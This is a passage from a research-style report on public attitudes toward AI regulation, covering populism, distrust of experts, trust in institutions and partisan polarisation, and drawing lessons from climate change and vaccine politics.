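| A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.125 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Person A detests elites but does not see politics as a struggle between good and evil at all. Person B is lukewarm on every component of populism. Averaging the components gives them the same populism score, while using only the lowest component gives A a 1, the minimum.

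Whether researchers average a person's component scores or use the lowest one can matter a lot. In German data, the two resulting scores had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. With a different questionnaire, the correlation was 0.64 in the United States and 0.39 in France. Both scores come from the same people's answers, so the scoring rule alone causes the mismatch.

Averaging the components of populism into one score can also change what a study appears to find. Across nine countries, people with high averaged scores tended to distrust parties, parliament and government. Wuttke and colleagues point out that, of the components, only anti-elitism was consistently linked to this distrust. A researcher could easily make the same mistake with AI by reporting that populists want to rein in AI companies after finding only that people who dislike elites want this.

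The argument for averaging component scores is that the average often predicts better than the lowest score. *Assessing the SciPop Scale across 68 Countries/Regions*, which used answers from 69,341 people, found that averaged scores explained more. This is useful in practice, but it does not answer the objection to averaging, because an average will also predict well when only one component is predictive. For AI policy, reporting the components separately is probably safest.

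### What happens when people hear that experts agree

Merkley's 2020 study tested how people who distrust experts respond to an expert consensus. It used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and a new survey of 3,614 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both covered climate change and the safety of nuclear power, genetically modified food and fluoride in drinking water. Distrust of experts was more consistently linked to people's views on these subjects than party or ideology was.

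Merkley ran the experiment within the Mechanical Turk survey and describes it in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research. Merkley told a random half of the respondents the expert consensus on each of the four subjects and told the other half nothing. All respondents then said how far they agreed with each expert position.

- Among people with little distrust of experts, those who read about the consensus were six points more supportive of the expert positions than those who did not.
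- Among people with strong distrust, those who read about it were nine points less supportive.

So the message helped with people already inclined to listen and backfired with the rest. Merkley estimates that 20% to 25% of Americans distrust experts. A campaign can win a majority without them, but it would do better not to provoke them.

Merkley also gave some respondents a news story containing populist rhetoric, adapted from a report on a Trump rally, and gave others a nonpolitical story. The populist story attributed the rhetoric either to Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, or to someone on the reader's own side (Trump for Republicans, Bernie Sanders for Democrats and independents). After the populist story, distrust was twice as strong a predictor of resistance to the consensus message. Populist rhetoric therefore seems to make existing distrust matter more, at least in the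 minutes after people read it.

Safety groups that share a stage with populists should worry that a speech against the oligarchs could prime the audience to reject the scientist who speaks next. But the scientists at those rallies attack the same companies as the politicians, whereas Merkley's respondents read about an anonymous consensus of experts, with no sign of whose side the experts were on.

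More recent work suggests that populists may be easier to persuade. In *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?*, Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 7,500 people in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic. Each person read four short scenarios in which experts gave advice about climate policy, immigration, home birth or the treatment of a transgender child. The researchers varied which side the advice took, whether the argument for it was strong or weak, and whether another expert source backed it. They also varied whether that source was independent or part of the government.

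People with stronger populist attitudes were less willing to accept the advice, though the gap varied a lot by country and subject. A strong argument, which gave reasons and cited research, raised acceptance by 0.22 points on a five-point scale compared with a weak one, and worked about as well on populists as on anyone else. Adding an independent expert source raised acceptance by only 0.05 points, and adding a government source did not help. Populists were also more likely to see political bias in the advice and to call the reasoning poor. These judgments accounted statistically for nearly all of their greater reluctance, but the study did not establish that the judgments caused the reluctance.

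In the most populist quarter of Peresman and colleagues' sample, 62% trusted scientists, compared with 87% in the least populist quarter. For specialised regulatory agencies, trust was 45% and 77%, and for the national government it was 8% and 47%. But the two groups were almost equally likely to find it acceptable for governments to let scientific experts determine policy (30% and 32%).

Populists in this study distrust the people who claim expertise, especially those close to the government, more than expertise itself. This is a problem for safety laws, which usually give an agency the final say. It also suggests that a good argument would persuade populists more than a list of famous signatories, like the one under the 2023 statement on extinction. Merkley's results do not really contradict this, because Merkley told people what experts believed, while Peresman and colleagues also gave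 the experts' reasons.

### Which experts people have in mind

These experiments did not cover AI, and their results may not transfer to it directly. On three of Merkley's four subjects, experts said that something was safe, and the people who feared it were rejecting the experts' view. On the fourth, climate change, experts warned of a danger. Distrust of experts can therefore make people more afraid of a technology or less afraid of a danger, depending on what the experts have said.

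AI experts tend to be more optimistic about AI than the public is. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 47% of the experts it surveyed, whom it found through AI conferences, were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the American public. On climate change and vaccine-preventable diseases, by contrast, scientists are usually more alarmed than the public.

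Most of the public is already worried about AI, more so than the average AI expert. Campaigners for expert-backed causes are usually described as trying to win over doubters by explaining how widely scientists agree about a danger. With AI, persuading the public to share the average expert's view would make people worry less, so AI companies would have more reason to fund such a campaign than safety groups would.

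However, people can be excited about AI without opposing rules for it. More than half of both groups in Pew's comparison were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, which used 2021 surveys of 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. The students were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it. People who expected AI to bring benefits were more willing to see it used, but that expectation did not drive their views on governance.

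O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also measured "techno-scepticism", which includes discomfort with new technology and cynicism about its developers' motives. They found it was an important influence on attitudes to AI. A techno-sceptic may distrust AI researchers because they are making AI.

Annenberg research on trust in scientists supports the same conclusion. Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and two colleagues, in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), used a national panel to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They asked whether people saw each group as credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct its mistakes and beneficial to society. Respondents rated AI scientists lowest overall, mainly because of one part of the prudence measure, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

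Safety groups voice a similar concern, so people who give AI scientists a low rating because AI research may have unintended consequences may be among the likeliest supporters of AI safety. Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the public's unease "invites transparent, well-communicated ongoing assessment" of how well regulation by industry or government works.

Distrust of AI scientists was also less political. Ideology and media habits predicted views of climate scientists, and of scientists in general, much better than they predicted views of AI scientists. This could change, because the panel ran from 2023 to 2025, mostly before the loudest arguments about AI.

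The phrase "AI scientists" covers the engineer who trains a model at OpenAI, the university researcher who warns about it and the official who tests it. Distrust of the engineer probably increases support for rules, while distrust of the official probably reduces support for rules the official would enforce. A survey question about "AI scientists" as a group cannot separate these effects, which could easily cancel out.

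### Trust in governments and companies

Several studies have examined more directly whether trust predicts support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 Americans that covered slowing AI development and outright bans, including a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

People who trusted governments more were more likely to support both slowing AI down and bans, after the researchers controlled for trust in AI companies, trust in AI itself, perceived risk and demographics. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI down, but their trust had no clear effect on support for bans. Perceived risk was much more strongly linked to support than either kind of trust. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in perceived risk went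 with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI down and 0.59 in support for bans, compared with 0.16 and 0.12 for trust in governments.

Even that modest effect of trust in government may be an overestimate. Two of the three questions used to measure trust were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and a person can think a government is powerful without trusting it. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, both figures fell to 0.08.

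In the unadjusted figures, people who said they trusted governments were actually somewhat less likely to want AI slowed down (a correlation of −0.28). This is probably because they also tended to trust AI companies and products. A campaign that looked for supporters among people who trust the government would therefore find many who have few worries about AI.

A larger and newer study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 whether AI requires regulation. Neither trust in government, trust in technology firms nor political ideology predicted their answers. People who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation.

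The two studies may have reached different results because their questions differed. People can easily agree that AI "requires regulation" without picturing anyone in charge of it, whereas a ban or a slowdown raises the question of who would enforce it. Lundgren and Tallberg also combined seven countries with very different governments, so trust could have opposite effects in, say, China and the United States that cancel out in the combined results. But both studies found that people who think AI is dangerous want rules, and neither gives much reason to think that low trust in government would change that.

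Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. The preference for government over company control was only about a quarter as large. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety than everyone else, but a stronger preference for government control. These results make it harder to portray AI safety as an elite obsession. They also point to a risk for safety groups, because the part of their programme that gives authority to officials appeals more to elites than to other people.

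A study from Spain adds evidence that support for AI rules depends on trust in experts. Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,269 people in April 2025 for *Citizens’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*. Those who thought experts rather than the government should make decisions were more likely to want AI regulation. So were people who trusted the European Parliament and felt close to the values of the European Union, which has its own AI law. Trust in Spain's national institutions made no clear difference. The strongest predictor was a general preference for state intervention over free markets.

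Despite this, AI rules seem to appeal to more than just admirers of experts. Populists who are fed up with politicians can favour expert rule too. The average answer on regulation was also well above the midpoint, at 6.88 out of 10, so many people who were unenthusiastic about expert rule must have favoured regulation.

### Why a consensus message about AI is hard to write

Even if a consensus message would work on most people, AI safety campaigners would have trouble finding a consensus to report. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The researchers also disagreed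 about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

A safety group could tell the public that a large share of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and an AI company could reply that two-thirds of them expect things to turn out well. Both claims would be true. Someone who heard both would learn that experts are divided, which is not what Merkley's respondents heard about climate change. The survey dates from late 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that many of these researchers may have changed their minds in either direction.

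The researchers broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority. A campaign could say that most experts want more safety research, but this is a modest claim that doesn't show a legislator which bill to support, and an AI company could readily make it too.

Campaigners can get around disagreement among experts by putting the burden of proof on those who say the technology is safe. In its appeal against superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe. Under that rule, expert disagreement is a reason to keep the ban, and campaigners don't have to show that most experts expect a disaster. This approach works for a ban but helps less with testing and audits, because auditors need an agreed standard for passing. When experts disagree about the standard, a company that fails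 can find a respectable scientist to say it should have passed.

### What researchers have yet to measure

Few studies include both populist attitudes and support for a specific AI safety rule in the same model. Miranda Olivares and colleagues come fairly close, but they did not use a populism scale, and they asked about regulation in general. The experiments on consensus and expert advice measured distrust or populism properly, but they covered topics such as fluoride and home birth.

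A better study would measure anti-elitism, populism and distrust of experts separately, with separate questions about company scientists, university researchers and government testers. It would then ask people about specific rules, chosen at random: a licence that an agency can refuse, a yearly audit, liability in court for harm, or a ban on new data centres. Distrust of experts should probably reduce support most for the licence and the audit, because both depend on an inspector's judgment, and least for the ban. For now that is a guess, and campaigners who need to know which rules a distrustful public will accept rely mostly on polls about whether there should be "more regulation".

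## Climate policy and how an expert issue becomes partisan

In March 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%, widening the gap between the parties from 11 percentage points to 41. Scientists had become more confident over those years, so the Republican shift is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Majorities of both parties currently want more regulation of AI, but the history of public opinion on climate change is a reason to doubt that this agreement will last.

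McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, took these figures from ten annual Gallup polls, each of about 1,000 adults. They used regressions to separate the effect of party from the effects of age, income, religious practice and other characteristics. The parties had also moved apart on what causes warming, how much they worried about it and whether it would threaten their way of life.

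Most of the change came from Republicans, much of it late. In March 2008, 42% of them still thought warming had begun. A year later, just after Barack Obama took office, only 32% did.

The gap between the parties was wider among college graduates than among people without a degree. Among Democrats, 79% of graduates thought global warming had begun, compared with 59% of people without a degree. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Republicans who said they understood global warming very well were less likely to think it had begun (37%) than those who claimed to understand it less well (44%). McCright and Dunlap's explanation is that people who follow an issue closely hear more about it from the politicians and news outlets they already trust. If they are right, explaining AI risk more clearly would do little to stop the parties from dividing over it.

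### The case for organised denial

The sociologists McCright and Dunlap trace the division to a campaign by the conservative movement and the fossil fuel industry. In *The Climate Change Denial Campaign*, they start their account in 1988, when the climate scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming was already under way. A United Nations panel of scientists largely confirmed this two years later. Governments met at the Rio "Earth Summit" in 1992 and negotiated limits on emissions in Kyoto in 1997.

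Conservative think tanks saw limits on emissions as a threat to free markets and began to attack the science, with money from conservative foundations and from oil and coal companies. McCright and Dunlap's *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000) catalogues their arguments that the evidence was weak, that a warmer world might be better, and that limiting emissions would do more harm than good. Over time, the think tanks' publications presented the science as increasingly uncertain and the damage from climate policy as increasingly certain.

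McCright and Dunlap's *Defeating Kyoto* argues that this opposition was a major reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto agreement. The think tanks promoted a small number of scientists who rejected the mainstream view. American journalists, who tended to treat quoting both sides as fairness, gave these scientists far more attention than their standing in the field deserved. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders took up the same claims. By the 2010 election, when the Tea Party was rising, doubt about climate change had become a test for Republican candidates.

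There is good evidence that this campaign existed, but less evidence that it changed voters' minds. The Gallup study did not measure what the think tanks published or who had read or heard it. The timing also fits poorly with industry as the main cause. McCright and Dunlap themselves report that many fossil fuel companies (though not ExxonMobil) stopped attacking the science after Kyoto and switched to green publicity, but public opinion divided most sharply about a decade later. The think tanks and conservative broadcasters kept attacking the science in the meantime, so the timing fits better with an explanation based on the conservative movement as a whole.

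### The case for a reaction against Democrats

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans were mainly reacting to Democrats. When the other party's leaders adopt a cause, voters can come to associate it with that party and turn against it. Al Gore is the obvious example. He was vice president during the Kyoto talks, ran for president in 2000 and then became the most famous climate campaigner in the world, so even Republicans who knew nothing about climate science could associate the cause with a Democrat.

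Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into quarterly measures of climate scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and annual measures for 1986 to 2014. They used software to track possible influences in news coverage over the same periods. Scepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, and Democrats' cues mattered most. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, and the results supported the view that these cues influence scepticism.

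Their earlier study of news coverage, *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), helps explain why Democrats might matter more than think tanks. Democratic politicians appeared often in climate stories, including in outlets that Republicans trusted. Organised sceptics appeared much less, and most people have never read a think tank report.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. News consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. So conservatives learned much of their scepticism about climate change from public figures, rather than simply applying a general hostility to science. Tesler's comparison does not show whether the figures who mattered most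 were Republicans, Democrats or think tank experts.

In both explanations, ordinary people take their views on a technical subject from leaders, but the leaders differ. The explanations are difficult to separate statistically because Democrats talk most about climate when a bill or treaty is under discussion, which is also when its opponents lobby hardest. Merkley and Stecula's online experiment avoids this problem but cannot reproduce twenty years of political conflict. The most plausible account combines the two, with think tanks supplying the arguments against climate science and Democrats' embrace of climate action giving Republican voters a reason to want those arguments.

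The explanations lead to different advice, however. Someone who blames organised denial would expose its funders, while someone who blames party cues would look for Republican messengers and worry when a leading Democrat made the cause a personal mission. The Future of Life Institute's attempts to put Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same stage make most sense as a precaution against AI safety becoming identified with one party.

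### Populists and climate scepticism

Party conflict is so strong in the United States that it can hide the influence of populism. The political scientist Robert Huber therefore studied Britain, where the parties were less divided over climate. *The role of populist attitudes in explaining climate change skepticism* (Huber 2020) uses answers from about 4,100 people whom the British Election Study surveyed in April and May 2016. They answered five questions that measured populist attitudes, and others about whether humans cause climate change and whether the government had gone too far in protecting the environment.

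Huber found that people with stronger populist attitudes were less likely to think that humans cause climate change, and more likely to think that environmental protection had gone too far. This was true on both the left and the right, after controls for party, ideology, education, income and other characteristics. Populism predicted scepticism less well than left-right ideology did, but it still made a substantial difference. When asked to choose between economic growth and the environment, populists leaned only slightly more towards growth.

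Huber argues that climate policy is an easy target for populists. The subject is abstract and technical, officials negotiate it at international summits that exclude the public, and its strongest supporters tend to be well educated and well off. Someone who already thinks the elite is corrupt will be suspicious of a cause that the whole elite seems to support.

Huber, Greussing and Eberl (2022), in *From populism to climate scepticism*, used data from the Austrian National Election Study to test whether populists' climate scepticism is linked to suspicion of politicians, scientists or both. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly variables are linked along a chain the researcher has proposed. Populists had less trust in political institutions and more negative attitudes towards science, and both were linked to climate scepticism. The method does not prove that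 populism leads to these attitudes, or that the attitudes lead to scepticism. If they do, better communication by scientists would address only part of the problem, because some populists doubt climate change partly out of distrust for the governments that would act on it.

The link between populism and climate scepticism varies by country and political leaning. Mancosu, Biancalana and colleagues (2026), in *Populist Attitudes, Ideology, and Climate Change Beliefs*, surveyed about 15,000 people in Italy, France, Poland, Germany, Sweden and Spain after the 2024 European elections. Populists were less likely overall to believe that humans cause climate change, but in many of the countries populism had no significant effect. The effect was strongest in Germany and Sweden, probably because climate is more politicised there. It was also stronger among left-wing people, because right-wing people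 tended to be more sceptical whether or not they were populists.

Populist parties vary too. In a 2025 lecture summarised by the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS, 2025), Huber reported that experts on parties in 31 European countries rated the more populist parties, on both left and right, as more sceptical of climate science and policy. Yet Mancosu and colleagues point to La France Insoumise, a French left-wing populist party that blames the economic elite for the climate crisis and politicians for protecting that elite. Populism can therefore support an expert-backed cause when campaigners persuade people that the elite is causing the harm. Left populists and MAGA populists already talk about AI this way.

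### Two carbon votes in Washington State

People who agree about a problem can still disagree about the solution. In 2016, voters in Washington State considered Initiative 732, which would have created the first carbon tax in any American state. The economist Yoram Bauman led the campaign for it. The tax would have reached $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide in its second year and then risen gradually. The state would have returned the money by cutting its sales tax by one percentage point, paying rebates to low-income working families and nearly abolishing a business tax on manufacturers.

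Bauman hoped that some conservatives would accept a carbon tax that did not make the government bigger. But much of the environmental left wanted to spend the money on clean energy, jobs and the neighbourhoods most harmed by pollution. An alliance of unions, environmental organisations and groups representing people of colour objected to the plan and complained that its sponsors had not properly consulted them. The state Democratic Party opposed it, and the Sierra Club, one of the country's largest environmental organisations, declined to support it. State officials forecast that the tax cuts would cost more than the carbon tax raised, though supporters disputed this. The initiative lost by 59.3% to 40.7%.

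Two years later the left put its own proposal, Initiative 1631, on the ballot. It would have charged large polluters a fee of $15 per tonne from 2020, rising by $2 a year plus inflation. The state would have spent the money on clean energy, forests, clean water and help for affected workers and communities. Unions, Native American tribes and most environmental groups supported it. Oil companies paid for most of the opposing campaign, which cost more than $30 million. The initiative lost by 56.6% to 43.4%.

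The second initiative, which united the left, did less than three points better than the first, in a state that Hillary Clinton had won by more than fifteen. The comparison is rough, because the second initiative faced a much richer opposition and a different electorate. The first lost by a wide margin, so the results do not show that division on the left defeated it. Neither way of using the money attracted a majority. Bauman's tax cuts lost him allies on the left without winning enough voters on the right, and the later spending plan gave conservatives little reason to vote yes.

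Washington State eventually put a price on carbon in 2021, when the legislature passed a law that caps emissions and makes companies buy permits. Legislators can bargain over details, which an initiative campaign cannot do once its text is on the ballot. In 2024 voters rejected a repeal of the law by about 62% to 38%. By then, its supporters could point to projects it was already funding.

The French "yellow vest" protests show that an expert-backed policy can provoke a backlash when its cost is easy to see. In November 2018, hundreds of thousands of people, many from small towns and the countryside, blocked roads to protest against a planned rise in fuel taxes, which the government had defended on environmental grounds. The rise was only about six cents on a litre of diesel, but people who drove to work would have noticed it every time they filled up. President Emmanuel Macron had also recently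 cut taxes on the wealthy, so it was easy to conclude that ordinary people were paying for the elite's priorities. Many protesters wanted him to restore the wealth tax, so their anger was at least partly about who would pay. The government cancelled the increase in December.

### AI laws before the parties took sides

AI was a much less partisan subject a few years ago. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022, mostly before the public had heard of ChatGPT. They emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. They also followed four cases of state regulation through hearings, debates and votes.

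In the survey, 65% of legislators preferred to start regulating AI rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something that would be easy to deal with. The parties disagreed much more about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 points less supportive of giving the government more staff and expertise on AI.

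Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which interested groups take part, and which policy area the issue falls into.

| Case | What the law required | Main problem in the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Public access to information about how the software works | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
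| Illinois, 2019 and 2021: AI in hiring | Notice and consent for AI analysis of video interviews; later, reports on applicants' race | Privacy, then racial bias | Bipartisan in 2019; some Republicans opposed the 2021 change |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Insurers had to test their systems and report the results | Racial discrimination | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and public schools | Several social and ethical concerns | Bipartisan, with Republicans divided |

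The Idaho case shows how redefining a problem can save a bill. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, first wanted to require proof that the software was free of racial bias. Opponents replied that the software did not consider race and that the existing bail system was the real injustice. Chaney then dropped the requirement and argued that the public should at least be able to "see inside the black box". The bill passed easily because few legislators wanted to defend secret software.

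The choice of policy tool mattered in Illinois. Legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell job applicants when AI would assess their interviews. Two years later, some Republicans objected to a bill requiring employers that relied solely on AI to select people for in-person interviews to report applicants' race to the state, even though it included no penalties. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have seen a weak rule as a step towards a stronger one, while Republicans may have hoped it would make a stronger one unnecessary.

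Colorado's two laws attracted different witnesses. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill or asked for major changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. At the 2022 hearings on facial recognition, all six academic witnesses favoured the restrictions, and only two industry representatives spoke against them. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", in which campaigners attach a new issue to whichever policy area offers them the best chance of success.

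Industry sometimes supported regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail payments, helped draft the Idaho bill. Its members stood to lose business if courts used software to release more people without bail. An established industry that AI threatens can therefore win Republican support for a rule that Republicans might reject if a civil rights group proposed it. But the industry may lose interest once its companies start using AI or go out of business.

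These cases are too few to show which trigger matters most. The two Colorado bills differed in their witnesses, their subject and the problem they addressed, and any of these could explain the different votes. All four cases involved bills that became law, so they leave out partisan fights that stopped a bill. The cases also concerned everyday uses of AI rather than catastrophe. In the survey, both parties were equally willing to consult academics on AI's ethical effects and on its implications for national security. This is encouraging for safety groups, but it is weak evidence because the survey had only 129 respondents.

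Local US officials became more supportive of AI regulation after the release of ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Republican support rose from 43% to 68% and Democratic support from 75% to 84%, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. Partisan disagreement shrank as AI drew more attention, the opposite of what happened with climate.

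Hatz and colleagues also found that Democratic and Republican officials differed more on policy than on the effects they expected AI to have. Democrats were more supportive of almost every remedy, from corporate taxes to audits of hiring software. These surveys are now dated, since officials answered them before either party's national leaders had done much about AI.

Party leaders have since sent clearer signals. Joe Biden issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October 2023. At an international AI summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the name of the federal AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Merkley and Stecula would expect an expert issue to become partisan in roughly this way. So far, though, the signals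 have changed official language more than Republican voters' opinions.

### Where AI differs from climate

The costs of AI safety rules fall mostly on a few companies, and hardly anyone else would notice if OpenAI had to pay for an audit. Cutting emissions, by contrast, affects how people drive, heat their homes and earn a living. It is therefore hard to imagine safety testing provoking mass protests like France's yellow vest movement. A ban on more advanced AI might deprive the public of better medicines or cheaper services, but people are usually less angry about missing out on things they have never had than about paying a new tax.

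Residents who object to a wind farm slow down climate policy, even if they support it in principle, while those who object to a data centre help the side that wants to restrict AI. Campaigners for AI rules can therefore find allies at town meetings, where climate campaigners often find opponents. This help is limited, because a company can build elsewhere and refusing a building permit does not get any AI model tested.

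The parties are also divided internally. Republican senators Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz want very different things from AI policy. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which a fellow Democrat had written. A voter who looks to either party for guidance will hear several answers, which makes it harder for the issue to become a test of party loyalty.

This difference may be the least durable. Republicans were once divided over climate too. Their 2008 presidential nominee, John McCain, campaigned on a cap-and-trade plan for carbon emissions. Only two years later, Republican candidates were under pressure to deny that climate change was a problem.

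## Vaccine politics and what happens when distrust of experts wins office

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for decades, became US health secretary in February 2025. He was an environmental lawyer who ran for president as a Democrat and then as an independent, before allying with Donald Trump in 2024 under the slogan "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA). Kennedy's followers are a closer match than climate sceptics for populists who distrust experts but want rules for AI companies. Climate sceptics mostly wanted the government to do less, while Kennedy's followers also wanted it to do more, particularly about chemicals in food and farming.

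### From a safety scare to a civil right

Doubts about vaccines used not to be clearly tied to the left or the right. Accounts of the modern scare usually start with a 1998 article by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield, which linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. MMR vaccination in Britain fell from 92% in 1995 to 79% in 2003, and *The Lancet* later retracted the article. *Populist politics and vaccine hesitancy in Western Europe* (Kennedy, 2019) describes how politicians with little else in common took up the doubts. The right-wing National Front in France objected to compulsory vaccination, and the left-wing Syriza government in Greece proposed letting parents opt out.

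A measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California made 125 people ill in 2015. The state legislature responded with SB 277, which stopped parents from citing personal beliefs to send unvaccinated children to school. Parents who worried about vaccine safety could now also complain that the state was forcing them to act against their convictions.

David Broniatowski and colleagues followed this change in *Facebook Pages, the “Disneyland” Measles Outbreak, and Promotion of Vaccine Refusal* (2020). They analysed more than 250,000 posts from October 2009 to October 2019 on 204 Facebook pages that opposed vaccines. The Communication Initiative's summary of the study gives the categories, which could overlap: 90 pages promoted civil liberties, 90 dealt with safety and effectiveness, and 61 with conspiracy theories. Only 16 were about alternative medicine and 7 about morality. Activity on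 the civil liberties pages rose at three points:

- In January 2015, during the Disneyland outbreak, posts about government compulsion became widespread.
- In April 2016, Wakefield's film *Vaxxed* came out. The civil liberties pages posted more, but much of it advertised the film.
- In January 2019, during another measles outbreak, the rise was strongest on pages named after states, such as "Michigan for Vaccine Choice". These told their followers which bills to oppose and which rallies to attend.

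Meanwhile, discussion of vaccine safety declined. In George Washington University's *Vaccine Opposition Online Uniting Around ‘Civil Liberties’ Argument* (2020), Broniatowski explained that the new civil liberties argument appeals to opponents because it lets them "sidestep the science, and instead debate about values". Another safety trial would not address the objection that the state has no right to require the injection.

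The study measured what activists posted, which may differ from what most hesitant parents thought. It also cannot separate the effect of SB 277 from that of the outbreak that led to it. But it shows that a movement with a political argument and state-level organisers existed before COVID-19. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Broniatowski said that protesters against lockdowns and masks were borrowing tactics directly from the anti-vaccine movement.

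### What a comparison of countries can show

Jonathan Kennedy found that vaccine doubt was more common in western European countries where populist parties won more votes. He compared these parties' vote shares in 14 countries in the 2014 European Parliament elections with the results of a 2015 survey on vaccines. The correlation was 0.79 for the share of people who disagreed that vaccines are important for children, and 0.72 for the share who disagreed that they are effective. For safety it was 0.50, which just missed statistical significance. Recio-Román, Recio-Menéndez and Román-González (2021), in *Vaccine Hesitancy and Political Populism*, also found more vaccine doubt in the more populist countries in Europe.

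These correlations are weak evidence that populist voters are the ones who doubt vaccines. Suppose 10% of people in one country vote for populists and 5% doubt vaccines, while in another country the figures are 30% and 15%. Both figures are three times as high in the second country, but every doubter in both countries could have voted for a mainstream party. In France, the National Front won 24.9% of the vote, but 41% of people had concerns about vaccine safety, so many of them must have voted for someone else or stayed at home.

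Something else about a country, such as a medical scandal or a long recession, could also increase both populism and vaccine doubt. Jonathan Kennedy could not run regressions to control for such things because he had data on only 14 countries. He checked education, economic development and religion separately and found little to explain the pattern.

A British poll he cites provides better evidence about individuals. In it, 28% of voters for the populist party UKIP thought the MMR vaccine was unsafe, compared with 6% of the general population. UKIP had not campaigned on the vaccine, so these voters probably did not get the idea from their party. Still, nearly three-quarters of UKIP voters did not call the vaccine unsafe, and the link varies from country to country, according to *Vaccination readiness and political party preference in Germany*. Campaigners should therefore not assume that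 people in a region that votes for populists reject science.

### When the experts changed their advice

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Canadian health officials advised ordinary people against wearing masks. In April 2020 they said masks could help, and in May they officially recommended them. Merkley and Loewen (2021), in *Anti-intellectualism and the Mass Public’s Response to the Covid-19 Pandemic*, used this reversal to study distrust of experts. They surveyed 27,615 Canadians between March and July 2020, using Merkley's earlier measure of distrust plus a question about the national public health agency.

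In early April, distrust of experts had no clear connection with wearing a mask. By July, the estimated share of people who had worn a mask in the past week had risen from 21% to 81% among the least distrustful, but had reached only 46% among people more distrustful than 95% of the sample. These estimates control for party, ideology, education and other characteristics. Left-right ideology showed no such pattern.

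The researchers also interviewed 4,910 people twice to track changes in the same person. Mask use rose by about 23 percentage points among the most trusting and by 7 points among people with high distrust. In a separate experiment, people chose between invented news stories. Those who trusted experts were 7 points more likely to choose a story if an expert appeared in the headline. This preference disappeared around the middle of the distrust scale, though distrustful people did not avoid stories with experts.

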